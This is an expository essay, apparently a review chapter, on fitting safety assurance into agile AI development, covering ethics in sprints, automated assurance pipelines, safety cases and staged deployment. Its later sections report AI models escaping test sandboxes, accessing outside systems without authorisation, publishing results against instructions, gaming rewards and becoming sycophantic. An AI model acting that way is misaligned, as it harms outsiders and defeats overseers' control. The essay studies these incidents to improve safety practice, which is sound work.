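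The first obstacle was the launch schedule. Product managers controlled time and money, and company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted ethics workers only after training a model, when a serious objection would mean a scramble or a delay. The second obstacle was that companies rewarded staff for revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of preventing harm were hard to quantify. One intern's task was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. The third was constant reorganisation, which broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

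Ali and colleagues directly link only the reorganisations to agile development, as a way of staying flexible. Scrum's rules don't require a company to keep reorganising its teams. Fixed launch dates and a review near the end are, if anything, more typical of sequential projects. Several interviewees wanted ethics work to start early. A few worked at companies that already required an impact assessment at the start of development and had a committee to review sensitive products, and most of them viewed this arrangement favourably.

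The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Ethics workers may also be more likely than their colleagues to think their company neglects ethics. But the researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

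### Commercial pressure and late discovery

These findings suggest that the critics may be blaming agile for the effects of commercial pressure. Kelts and Sharma themselves describe an industry in which funding often goes to whoever is first, and note that Google held back its chatbot Bard for years, then released it within months of ChatGPT. Other research on ethics at work tends to support this view. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviews the literature and identifies four common barriers, none of which is agile development: a belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act, modularity and organisational culture. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) likewise blames organisational norms that put market pressure above ethical principles, and recommends adding ethical checkpoints to agile methods rather than abandoning them.

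A company in a hurry could also rush through a V-model, and would have fewer chances to discover its mistakes. Kelts and Sharma concede that agile is better in this respect and do not want to get rid of it.

However, the development process still matters when there is commercial pressure. A manager who wants to skip a safety review in a sequential project has to cancel a planned stage, and people will notice. Ordinary Scrum may have no such stage. Agile probably doesn't create the pressure, but it can remove some of the obstacles to giving in to it. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to compare agile and sequential teams working to similar deadlines, which none of these studies did.

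### Ethics owners, records and deliberate delay

Kelts and Sharma's first remedy is to put an "ethics owner" in each team, a technically skilled specialist in safety, security, privacy and ethics who looks at the whole product. This would help with the scattered knowledge, but in their own simulation, other people stopped thinking about the problem when the group had an obvious expert. They call this a catch-22. Ali and colleagues also found in interviews that many ethics workers already had the relevant expertise but lacked the authority to change a product before launch.

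The critics would also train everybody else to think about a product's wider effects. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a Princeton-style university course of this kind, which included the Agile Ethics role-plays. The researchers, who included Kelts, asked 67 students who had taken the course and 315 who had not about imaginary products. On a seven-point scale of moral awareness, the course group averaged 5.77 and the others 5.20. But there was no significant difference when the description left the ethical problem unstated, which is how problems usually reach a developer. The students had chosen the course themselves, so even the overall difference may not be due to the teaching.

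A second remedy is a partial return to documentation. Kelts and Sharma would also require companies to share important safety information with the government and one another, which means companies would have to write it down. But Gogoll argues that a developer who doesn't know how people will use the software can't tell which details are worth reporting. A developer told to record anything with ethical implications would therefore miss the address step in the insurance example. More specific instructions, such as a requirement to list every source of data and its purpose, would be more likely to catch it.

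The third remedy is "thoughtful delay", although Kelts and Sharma do not specify how long it should last or what it should precede. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for teams that use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write their code. People who wrote the code themselves could reflect as they wrote, but an agent may choose a software library and build several components on it before a developer looks at the code. Changing the library then means redoing the work.

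Reichel and colleagues would therefore pause the agent before decisions with large consequences and let it run freely otherwise. Pausing too early is also wasteful, because the developer doesn't yet have enough information to decide. Their proposal is more useful than a general call to slow down, but they have not tested it. They base it on 20 sources about slow software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature, and most of those sources assume that humans write the code.

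### Ethical deliberation inside sprints

Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2021), in *Empowered and Embedded*, take almost the opposite view from Kelts and Sharma. They argue that agile development suits ethical deliberation particularly well, for five reasons:

- Most software companies already use agile methods, so they would not need a new process.
- Flat hierarchies give developers the freedom to act on their own judgement.
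- Team members talk constantly and know about one another's work.
- Each sprint produces working software, so people can discuss an actual product instead of speculating.
- The end of the sprint forces a decision, or at least a conscious choice to continue the discussion in the next one.

Their practical suggestions are modest. A team could hold an ethical discussion after a daily meeting once a fortnight, or write user stories about the experiences of minorities, and it would document the results. The developers would deliberate themselves, because they reject putting a permanent ethicist in every team on the grounds that small companies could not afford one and there are too few qualified people.

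The third reason contradicts Kelts and Sharma, who think agile teams hoard information. Both descriptions are probably true of some teams. Zuber and colleagues describe agile as its advocates intend it, while the critics describe what they believe happens at companies under pressure. Neither side has measured how well agile teams share information.

Gogoll, one of Zuber's co-authors, has since become more cautious. He still thinks flat hierarchies help developers to be heard. But a retrospective will not reveal that last sprint's technical choice was an ethical one if nobody there thinks of it in those terms. The product owner, who knows the users best, seldom hears about such details, and short sprints keep everyone's attention on what they can ship next. Gogoll recommends "ethical interrupts", regular pauses in the sprint cycle when the team returns to basic questions.

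Agile practice can discourage teams from asking whether to build a feature at all. Several of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed described a case in which the right solution was not to use AI. A team with a working prototype and a sprint deadline is unlikely to reach that conclusion, which is a drawback of the concreteness that Zuber and colleagues value.

*Reflexivity and AI start-ups* (Innocenti, 2025) proposes a version for small companies where nobody has time to understand the whole product. Each person would watch for conflicts between their job and their other responsibilities to society and report them to colleagues, who would assess them and pass them on. This proposal also depends on people recognising problems, and it is purely theoretical.

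Practical experience is scarce, but work on sustainability offers an example. *Integrating Sustainability Concerns into Agile Software Development Process* (2024) describes researchers' work with a company that was using Scrum to build an online marketplace for hired labour. The team rated the likelihood and level of the software's possible effects on sustainability, and discussed sustainability again in retrospectives. This suggests that a team can fit such discussions into its sprints, but one company's experience with sustainability is weak evidence of whether they would prevent harm from an AI system.

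Zuber and colleagues acknowledge that agile methods are harder to use in safety-critical fields such as medicine, aerospace and car-making, where regulators often require particular processes and elaborate documents. They observe that true agile practice is more common among teams that make websites or phone apps than among those that make brakes or brain monitors. Their proposal therefore fits best where formal safety assurance is least common. The X-ray team could still use the fortnightly discussion to look for hazards that its specialists had missed, but it would also need a hazard analysis and an independent assessor.

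## Producing safety evidence automatically with every change

Supporters of continuous assurance agree with the critics that safety work falls behind in agile teams, but they blame the tools. People still gather most safety evidence by hand. If an audit takes two weeks and the team releases every two weeks, the team must either slow down or let its evidence go out of date. Software that updated the evidence whenever the system or its environment changed would keep it current without slowing releases.

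Most software teams already have a release pipeline, a series of automated steps that build each new version, test it and deliver it to users. *AI Assurance* (2026) proposes that any change to the code, the model or the prompt should also trigger evaluations with defined pass marks. An AI system can score differently on the same evaluation from one day to the next, so it takes consistently high scores over several weeks, rather than a single pass, to provide strong evidence.

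Standards bodies have begun to support the idea. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from the European standards organisation ETSI, describes an approach based on recurring measurement and automatic evidence collection. Ordinary audit documents often describe how a system worked months ago (Help Net Security, *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*).

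### One model update, step by step

In the invented example, the X-ray team has now collected enough bedside images to retrain its model, and it hopes to delete the rule that marks every bedside image urgent. The update goes through the pipeline as follows.

1. The pipeline calculates a hash of the training images, the code and the new model. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file, so the team can later show that the hospital is running the model it tested.
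2. Automated tests run the model on 500 bedside images and 1,000 images of standing patients, all showing collapsed lungs. It ranks one bedside image too low, which is within the limit. But it ranks seven standing patients too low, compared with four before retraining.
3. The limit for standing patients is four, so the pipeline blocks the release. The team adds more standing patients to the training data and tries again. The next model ranks one bedside image and three standing patients too low, and the pipeline lets it through.
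4. The pipeline stores both sets of results with the hashes, the date and the lines of the safety case that they support.
5. Once the model is in use, a monitor compares incoming images with the test images. When the hospital replaces a scanner the following year, the images change, and an alert tells the team to reassess the model.

A team testing by hand might have checked only the bedside images, because those were what it had added. With automation, repeating every test takes little effort, which removes much of the difficulty that retraining causes for SafeScrum's change impact analysis. Some difficulty remains because repeated attempts on the same images make a lucky pass more likely.

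### Policy-as-code

The pipeline could block the release in step 3 because the team had written its limits as policy-as-code, which means rules that a computer can check. A program called a policy engine compares the rules with facts about a proposed release and returns a decision such as "allow", "warn" or "deny" (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*). The rules are kept in their own files, so a safety specialist can change a limit without editing the product's code, and the version history shows who changed it.

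In plain pseudocode, the X-ray team's rule might look like this:

```
DENY the release if any of these is true:
    the model, code or training images have no recorded hash
    a test result belongs to a different model
    low-ranked bedside images > 1 out of 500
    low-ranked standing patients > 4 out of 1,000
    the safety expert has not approved the hazard log

WARN the team if:
    the average confidence score has moved by more than 5%

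Otherwise ALLOW the release
```

The engine can confirm that the safety expert approved the hazard log, but not that the expert read it.

Policy-as-code is still rare in AI. Foalem and colleagues studied 399 open-source projects that used it, and classed 1% as machine-learning operations and 0.2%, or about one project, as AI or research. Companies may use policy-as-code more in their private code.

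*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. The pipeline checks 15 before deployment, 14 at release and 14 while the system is running.

The law requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, but a computer needs a number. Paul and Nandy calculate one from three figures that the company must declare:

required pass rate = the higher of (floor) and (documented rate − tolerated drop)

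The floor comes from a published benchmark or standard, and the documented rate comes from the company's technical documentation. If the floor is 90%, the documented rate is 96%, and the company tolerates a drop of two percentage points, the system must pass 94% of the tests. If the documented rate is only 91%, the same drop would allow 89%, so the floor of 90% applies. People still have to choose these three figures, but the pipeline stores them with their sources instead of leaving them hidden in a script, so an assessor can dispute them.

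Paul and Nandy tried the pipeline on two corporate systems. One was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field by looking up answers in 84,000 documents. The company kept rebuilding this collection but, because the model had not changed, never reassessed the chatbot. Three rebuilds over six weeks raised the rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1%. Comparing hashes would have stopped this at the first rebuild. Depending on the kind of change, the pipeline requires automated retesting within four hours, a human review within 48 hours or a full reassessment.

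The pipeline found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot, and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. It also found all four problems in the other system, which wrote marketing text. The full set of checks before deployment added about 45 minutes to the chatbot's pipeline.

These are good results, but a comparison with a manual audit cannot reveal problems that both methods missed. Neither system could physically injure anyone, and Paul and Nandy call for trials in healthcare and other fields. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the pipeline had flagged. Later releases should produce fewer failures, but someone will still have to interpret each one.

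### Making a safety case checkable

A release rule determines whether a new version passes, but does not show which claims in the safety case a change has undermined. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposed adding notes to a safety argument so that software could highlight suspect evidence, much as programmers' tools identify files that are out of date.

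*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of analysis to machine learning. Its example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. A safety case that holds in one factory may fail in another with narrower corridors or faster vehicles.

The safety case has the shape of a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Cheng and colleagues turn each of these end points into a metric or a logical formula, so that a computer can work out whether it is still valid. One claim is that braking for an object that isn't there is a nuisance and not a danger. Slightly simplified, the formula behind it is:

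If the gap to the vehicle behind is at least that vehicle's longest braking distance, and the system brakes for an object that isn't there, the gap stays above zero until the vehicle has stopped.

Each term has tags that engineers can search for, such as "rear agent" and "braking distance". Suppose vehicles in the first factory keep four metres apart and need three metres to stop, but heavier vehicles in the second factory need five. The four-metre gap is now too short, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. A search for "braking distance" finds all the evidence that depends on it, and the prototype can mark the affected evidence in red.

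An "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the formula would still pass in the second factory even though it no longer protects anyone. The safety case therefore also needs a separate check that vehicles keep the required gap.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three responses to a change. If all the evidence remains valid, the team updates the stored figures and may repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits, people have to rewrite it. This could happen if the team replaced a model that draws boxes around objects with one that labels every pixel, because the new model would make different kinds of mistakes.

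Later tools have automated more of this work. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) connected the safety case of an underwater vehicle to its design models and other engineering files, so that software could trace a change in a file to the claims that relied on it. Their tools can also check the argument's logic with a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues wrote a plugin for a robot that inspects nuclear stores (*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, 2025). Whenever an engineer saves a changed safety property, the plugin checks it against a mathematical model of the robot and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case. They also plan for monitors to reopen a claim when confidence in it falls below a set level, such as 0.95. So far they have built only the design stage. The monitors,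 the handling of later updates and support for components that learn are future work.

Nobody has yet settled how much a surprising result from live use should weaken a safety claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) envisages safety cases in which such results can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim, but notes that researchers still need to develop the rules for this.

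### The tender-evaluation case

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable outline for arguing that an AI system is still acceptably safe after an update. The development team shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does not score significantly worse than the old one, that indicators from the live system are within limits the team set in advance, and that somebody approved the revised safety case. If each version is compared only with the previous one, ten updates that each make the system slightly worse could all pass. A fixed minimum like Paul and Nandy's would prevent this.

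The same paper describes a practical example, a government pilot that evaluates tenders, the bids companies make for public contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Bids have no correct score to check against, so Lee and colleagues argued that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate of inconsistency was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model. The limit was 5%, and they concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

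A pipeline could easily recalculate these figures whenever OpenAI changed the model or the government changed its scoring rules, but they are fairly weak evidence of safety. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. Lee and colleagues also applied the 5% limit to the inconsistency rate itself, not to the difference between the two arrangements, so a rate of 4.9% would have passed even though it is much worse than the 3.0% for two people. Most importantly, consistent reviews can still be unfair, since two reviewers who were equally prejudiced against small firms would agree perfectly.

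The published safety case covers one version of the system, so it does not show how well the case would hold up after an update. Lee and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring but acknowledge that live data could overwhelm the people maintaining a safety case. They also note that automatically revising the structure of an argument is computationally difficult.

### A review of 44 studies

Most of these examples are prototypes, and a systematic review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, suggests that this is typical. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) searched six databases, screened 2,590 records and read 455 papers in full. They kept the 29 that described a practical mechanism for machine learning in use, not only principles. They then added 11 studies by following citations and four by checking conference programmes from 2026.

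The selection involved a lot of judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed the full papers, their agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They resolved their differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen a rather different set.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Drift monitoring | Software compares live data with earlier data | A phishing detector that identified a change within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second |
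| Lineage records | Hashes and version histories connect each model to its data and code | A system that also records who labelled the training data |
| Policy-as-code gates | The pipeline blocks a release if evidence is missing or a check fails | A framework with stricter checks for models that pose a higher risk |
| Safety cases | An argument connects claims to tests and live monitoring | The pedestrian-braking system SMIRK, which has a safeguard against unfamiliar images |

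An American registry called Assess-AI would be especially useful to the X-ray team. It extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports at many hospitals and compares them with the AI's findings. Local staff then investigate the disagreements.

Several studies in the review contain strong prototypes or controlled experiments, but fewer demonstrate long-term use in real production. Nirujan and colleagues treat their ratings of maturity as rough comparisons, so the review does not support an exact percentage. They found several barriers to adoption:

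- Teams rarely record the necessary evidence. In 85 open-source projects with tools for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers logged training results but seldom anything about fairness or privacy.
- Monitors produce so many unhelpful alerts that some teams ignore them or switch them off.
- Documents that people write by hand soon stop matching the software.
- Principles such as fairness do not specify what to measure, and different people turn them into different rules.
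- The true outcome may arrive late or never. If an AI warning leads doctors to prevent an illness, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.
- Some pipelines use a language model as a judge, and its verdict can change when somebody merely reorders the examples. The judge then needs assurance too.

The first two barriers count against the view that the conflict is mainly about tooling. Nirujan and colleagues conclude that researchers have proposed plenty of mechanisms, and that the difficulty is sustaining them in everyday work. For example, an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for monitoring drift. Tools that took less effort to use would help. But under the launch pressure that Ali and colleagues described, a manager could still raise the limit in the X-ray team's rule from four to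 seven. Policy-as-code would record the change but not necessarily prevent it.

### Hazards and arguments that no test covers

An automated pipeline updates only the evidence that someone has configured it to collect. The X-ray team had no test for bedside images until a radiologist told them of the danger, so before then the software could have passed every automated check. Paul and Nandy warn of misplaced confidence because a passing pipeline "certifies only the criteria encoded".

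Monitoring can partly make up for this. A monitor might have flagged the bedside images as unusual, and Cheng and colleagues start a new analysis after near-collisions or unfamiliar images. But an alert that images look different does not show how a patient could be harmed. Some hazards also arise without a change in the data. When doctors started sending patients home because of the "probably normal" label, the images, code and model could all have stayed the same. A person would have had to watch how the doctors used the software to notice the hazard.

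Judging an argument is also difficult to automate. A theorem prover can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. For example, the argument in the X-ray team's safety case depends on the two failures being independent. Both failure rates could stay within their limits every week even if that premise were false.

A formula that a computer has proved may not mean what people think it means. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of their formulas as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower "caution" mode. As written, the formula requires only that at some point the radiation is at warning level while the robot is in caution mode. A robot that responded only to the fourth warning would satisfy it. A separate check covers the robot's speed after every radiation reading, so the design may well be sound. But a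 safety case generated from the first formula would contain a stronger claim than the computer had proved.

AI agents that write software could make such mistakes harder to notice. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, observes that if similar models produce the code, the specification and the tests, all three may contain the same misunderstanding, so they would agree without being independent evidence. Britto, who works at the telecoms company Ericsson, would limit what an agent may do according to how strong the current evidence is. An agent might be allowed to prepare a change but not release it, and it would automatically lose permissions when evidence went out of date. This is a research proposal, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

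Once a person has found a hazard, however, automation is very good at making sure nobody forgets it. The X-ray team could add a test of how often its two failures coincide, and the pipeline would repeat that test for every later release. Continuous assurance therefore works best alongside the hazard analysis in SafeScrum, which finds problems but relies on people to recheck them. Paul and Nandy's pipeline saved 54 hours on a single audit, time a company could use to look for new hazards or to release more often.

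## Releasing in stages and learning from use

Supporters of staged release argue that some hazards appear only when a system is in use, such as doctors' reliance on the X-ray software's "probably normal" label. They say a company should therefore give a system to a few people first, watch what happens, and then widen access or withdraw it. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and considers it a safety method in its own right.

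### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases staged release on how the company expects AI to progress. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. In that case, developers would learn little from earlier systems and should treat them with more caution than their abilities seemed to need. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2, which it initially withheld for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can learn from each one how to make the next safer while society adapts.

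The argument depends on lessons from one model carrying over to the next, and OpenAI concedes that these lessons are "useful but not definitive". The company also does not promise to release everything to the public. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the best evidence for the policy. It describes a model, not yet available to the public, that works alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed test environment, then published results on a public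 website despite instructions to post them only inside the company.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time can lead to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the rest to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had observed no serious circumvention.

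OpenAI found the problem while few people had access, which is how the method is supposed to work. But several weeks is a short time, and replaying known failures is a fairly easy test for safeguards the company built in response to them.

### From internal use to rollback

OpenAI and Anthropic describe broadly similar steps, mainly in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results.

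| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Some staff use the model under monitoring, and the company can pause access | Automated monitors review most internal work by AI agents |
| Pre-release evaluation | Automated tests, hands-on use by experts, and safety tests that can block a launch | Tests by staff and outside partners, and a published safety report with each model |
| Limited release | A/B tests with a small number of users, and sometimes a trial that users choose to join | Early access for selected partners, some of whom receive a version with fewer safeguards |
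| Monitoring | The company studies usage and user feedback | Software blocks prohibited cyber activity in real time |
| Rollback | The company can return users to the previous version | In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards |

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both companies have released models to selected partners first and have slowed or paused some releases.

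For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether release is safe enough.

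In August 2026 the higher threshold began to affect training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

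Smaller updates receive less scrutiny. In May 2025 OpenAI put every candidate update to ChatGPT through its ordinary tests, but it checked for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, only if the model was "potentially frontier". It reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product features. OpenAI could therefore skip both for an update that changed only a model's personality. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, it released five major updates that focused on personality and helpfulness.

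In 2024, Google DeepMind instead aimed to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities on a schedule, after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. For an update between two rounds of tests, the developer has to rely on the safety margin left by the earlier round.

Triggers like these suit risks that grow with a model's abilities. They are much less likely to catch a model that is no more capable than before but treats people differently.

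### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The problem came from how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

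Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal prefers a candid answer and users' ratings prefer a flattering one:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Score from users' ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if only the main signal counts | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 60% and ratings for 40% | 0.68 | **0.72** |

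With these scores, training rewards flattery over candour once the ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though the main signal still scores candour higher.

The model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

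The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective doubts. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure probably affected a great many of them.

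OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them and give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

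Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that three days of use exposed a problem the automated tests had missed, and that OpenAI could reverse the update. But some of its experts had sensed the problem before release, so wider use mainly provided enough evidence to outweigh the good scores.

The A/B test is a more serious problem, because it was supposed to be the cautious stage. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the company had just trained the model partly to earn those ratings. A model that pleased people too much would therefore tend to do well. Keeping the test group small limited how many people were affected, but it did not make these measures better at detecting harm.

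### Harm that arrives before the evidence

Critics object that staged release exposes people to a system before anyone knows whether it is safe. About seven weeks before the GPT-4o update, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised the company's account of its safety policy. He argued that the account biased OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

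This objection is not entirely fair to the document, which also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But it describes the GPT-4o decision fairly well, since the testers' doubts were far from incontrovertible. OpenAI later promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence, which partly answers the objection.

Rare harms are especially hard to handle with a gradual release, because a trial large enough to detect one will usually cause it. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of revealing nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the company needs about 30,000 users and should expect to harm three of them. That is still clearly better than releasing the update immediately to 500 million people, which would harm about 50,000. But people in an A/B test may not know they are in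 one, unlike patients in a drug trial, who agree to take part.

The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the harm and connects it to the software. This is doubtful with sycophancy, because the people it misleads may rate the model most highly.

Rollback has limits too. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o could not undo any impulsive decision a user had made with encouragement from the new one. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had published, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. OpenAI's list of possible AI failures includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and learning from the first occurrence of that would be no use.

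Staged release therefore works best when harm appears quickly, affects each person only slightly and stops when the company withdraws the system. The X-ray team could avoid exposing patients to much of the risk by running a new model silently for a month, recording its rankings while radiologists continued to use the old model's. But a silent trial would not have revealed the danger of the "probably normal" label, because doctors can't rely too much on a label they don't see.

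### Tests that affected real systems

Testing before release can raise these objections too, even though no customer is involved. During 2026, several tests of models' cybersecurity skills affected outsiders. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents. The models had been asked to break into a simulated network and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation.

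Anthropic identified the first three incidents after scanning about 141,000 records of test runs. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August. In a wider search of some 481 million records, it found nothing else as serious. At first the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for part of the simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task.

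Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in about 30% of cases, although Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulated results apply to the real world.

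Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain the case.

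Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases during tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the impact minimal. One public body affected was the Philadelphia police, whose website received a false tip about a homicide, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

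After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and it added others before resuming. Software now monitors for attempts to leave that environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asked its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, to check that the exercise has a solution, and to monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than only stating that it has no access. After the October cases, the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

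These incidents are an exception to the usual pattern, in which exposure grows from one stage to the next, because models reached the outside world during testing in a more dangerous form than any ordinary customer would encounter. Testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that accompany released models to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it analysed in depth.

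A hazard analysis for an AI system should therefore cover the tests as well as the product. The X-ray team would have a small version of this problem if somebody connected its test server to the hospital's real queue. Software that can only rank images would do limited damage there, but an agent that can write programs and use the internet has many more ways to cause harm.

### Public testing under the EU AI Act

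A company that tests with real users also has to know whether the law treats the test as research or as a release. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market, but the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, identifies three common practices that may fall between the two:

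- **Public comparisons.** Developers put unreleased models on websites such as LMArena, where members of the public compare their answers with those of other models.
- **A/B tests.** A company sends some users of an existing product to a new version.
- **Private previews.** Selected business customers try a new version before its commercial release.

The Act's definitions do not settle the matter. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so a free preview is not automatically research. Real-world testing means temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that it conforms to the rules. That definition fits a tool for ranking job applicants better than a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. It also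 fits poorly with a test that was meant to be a simulation but accidentally reached the internet.

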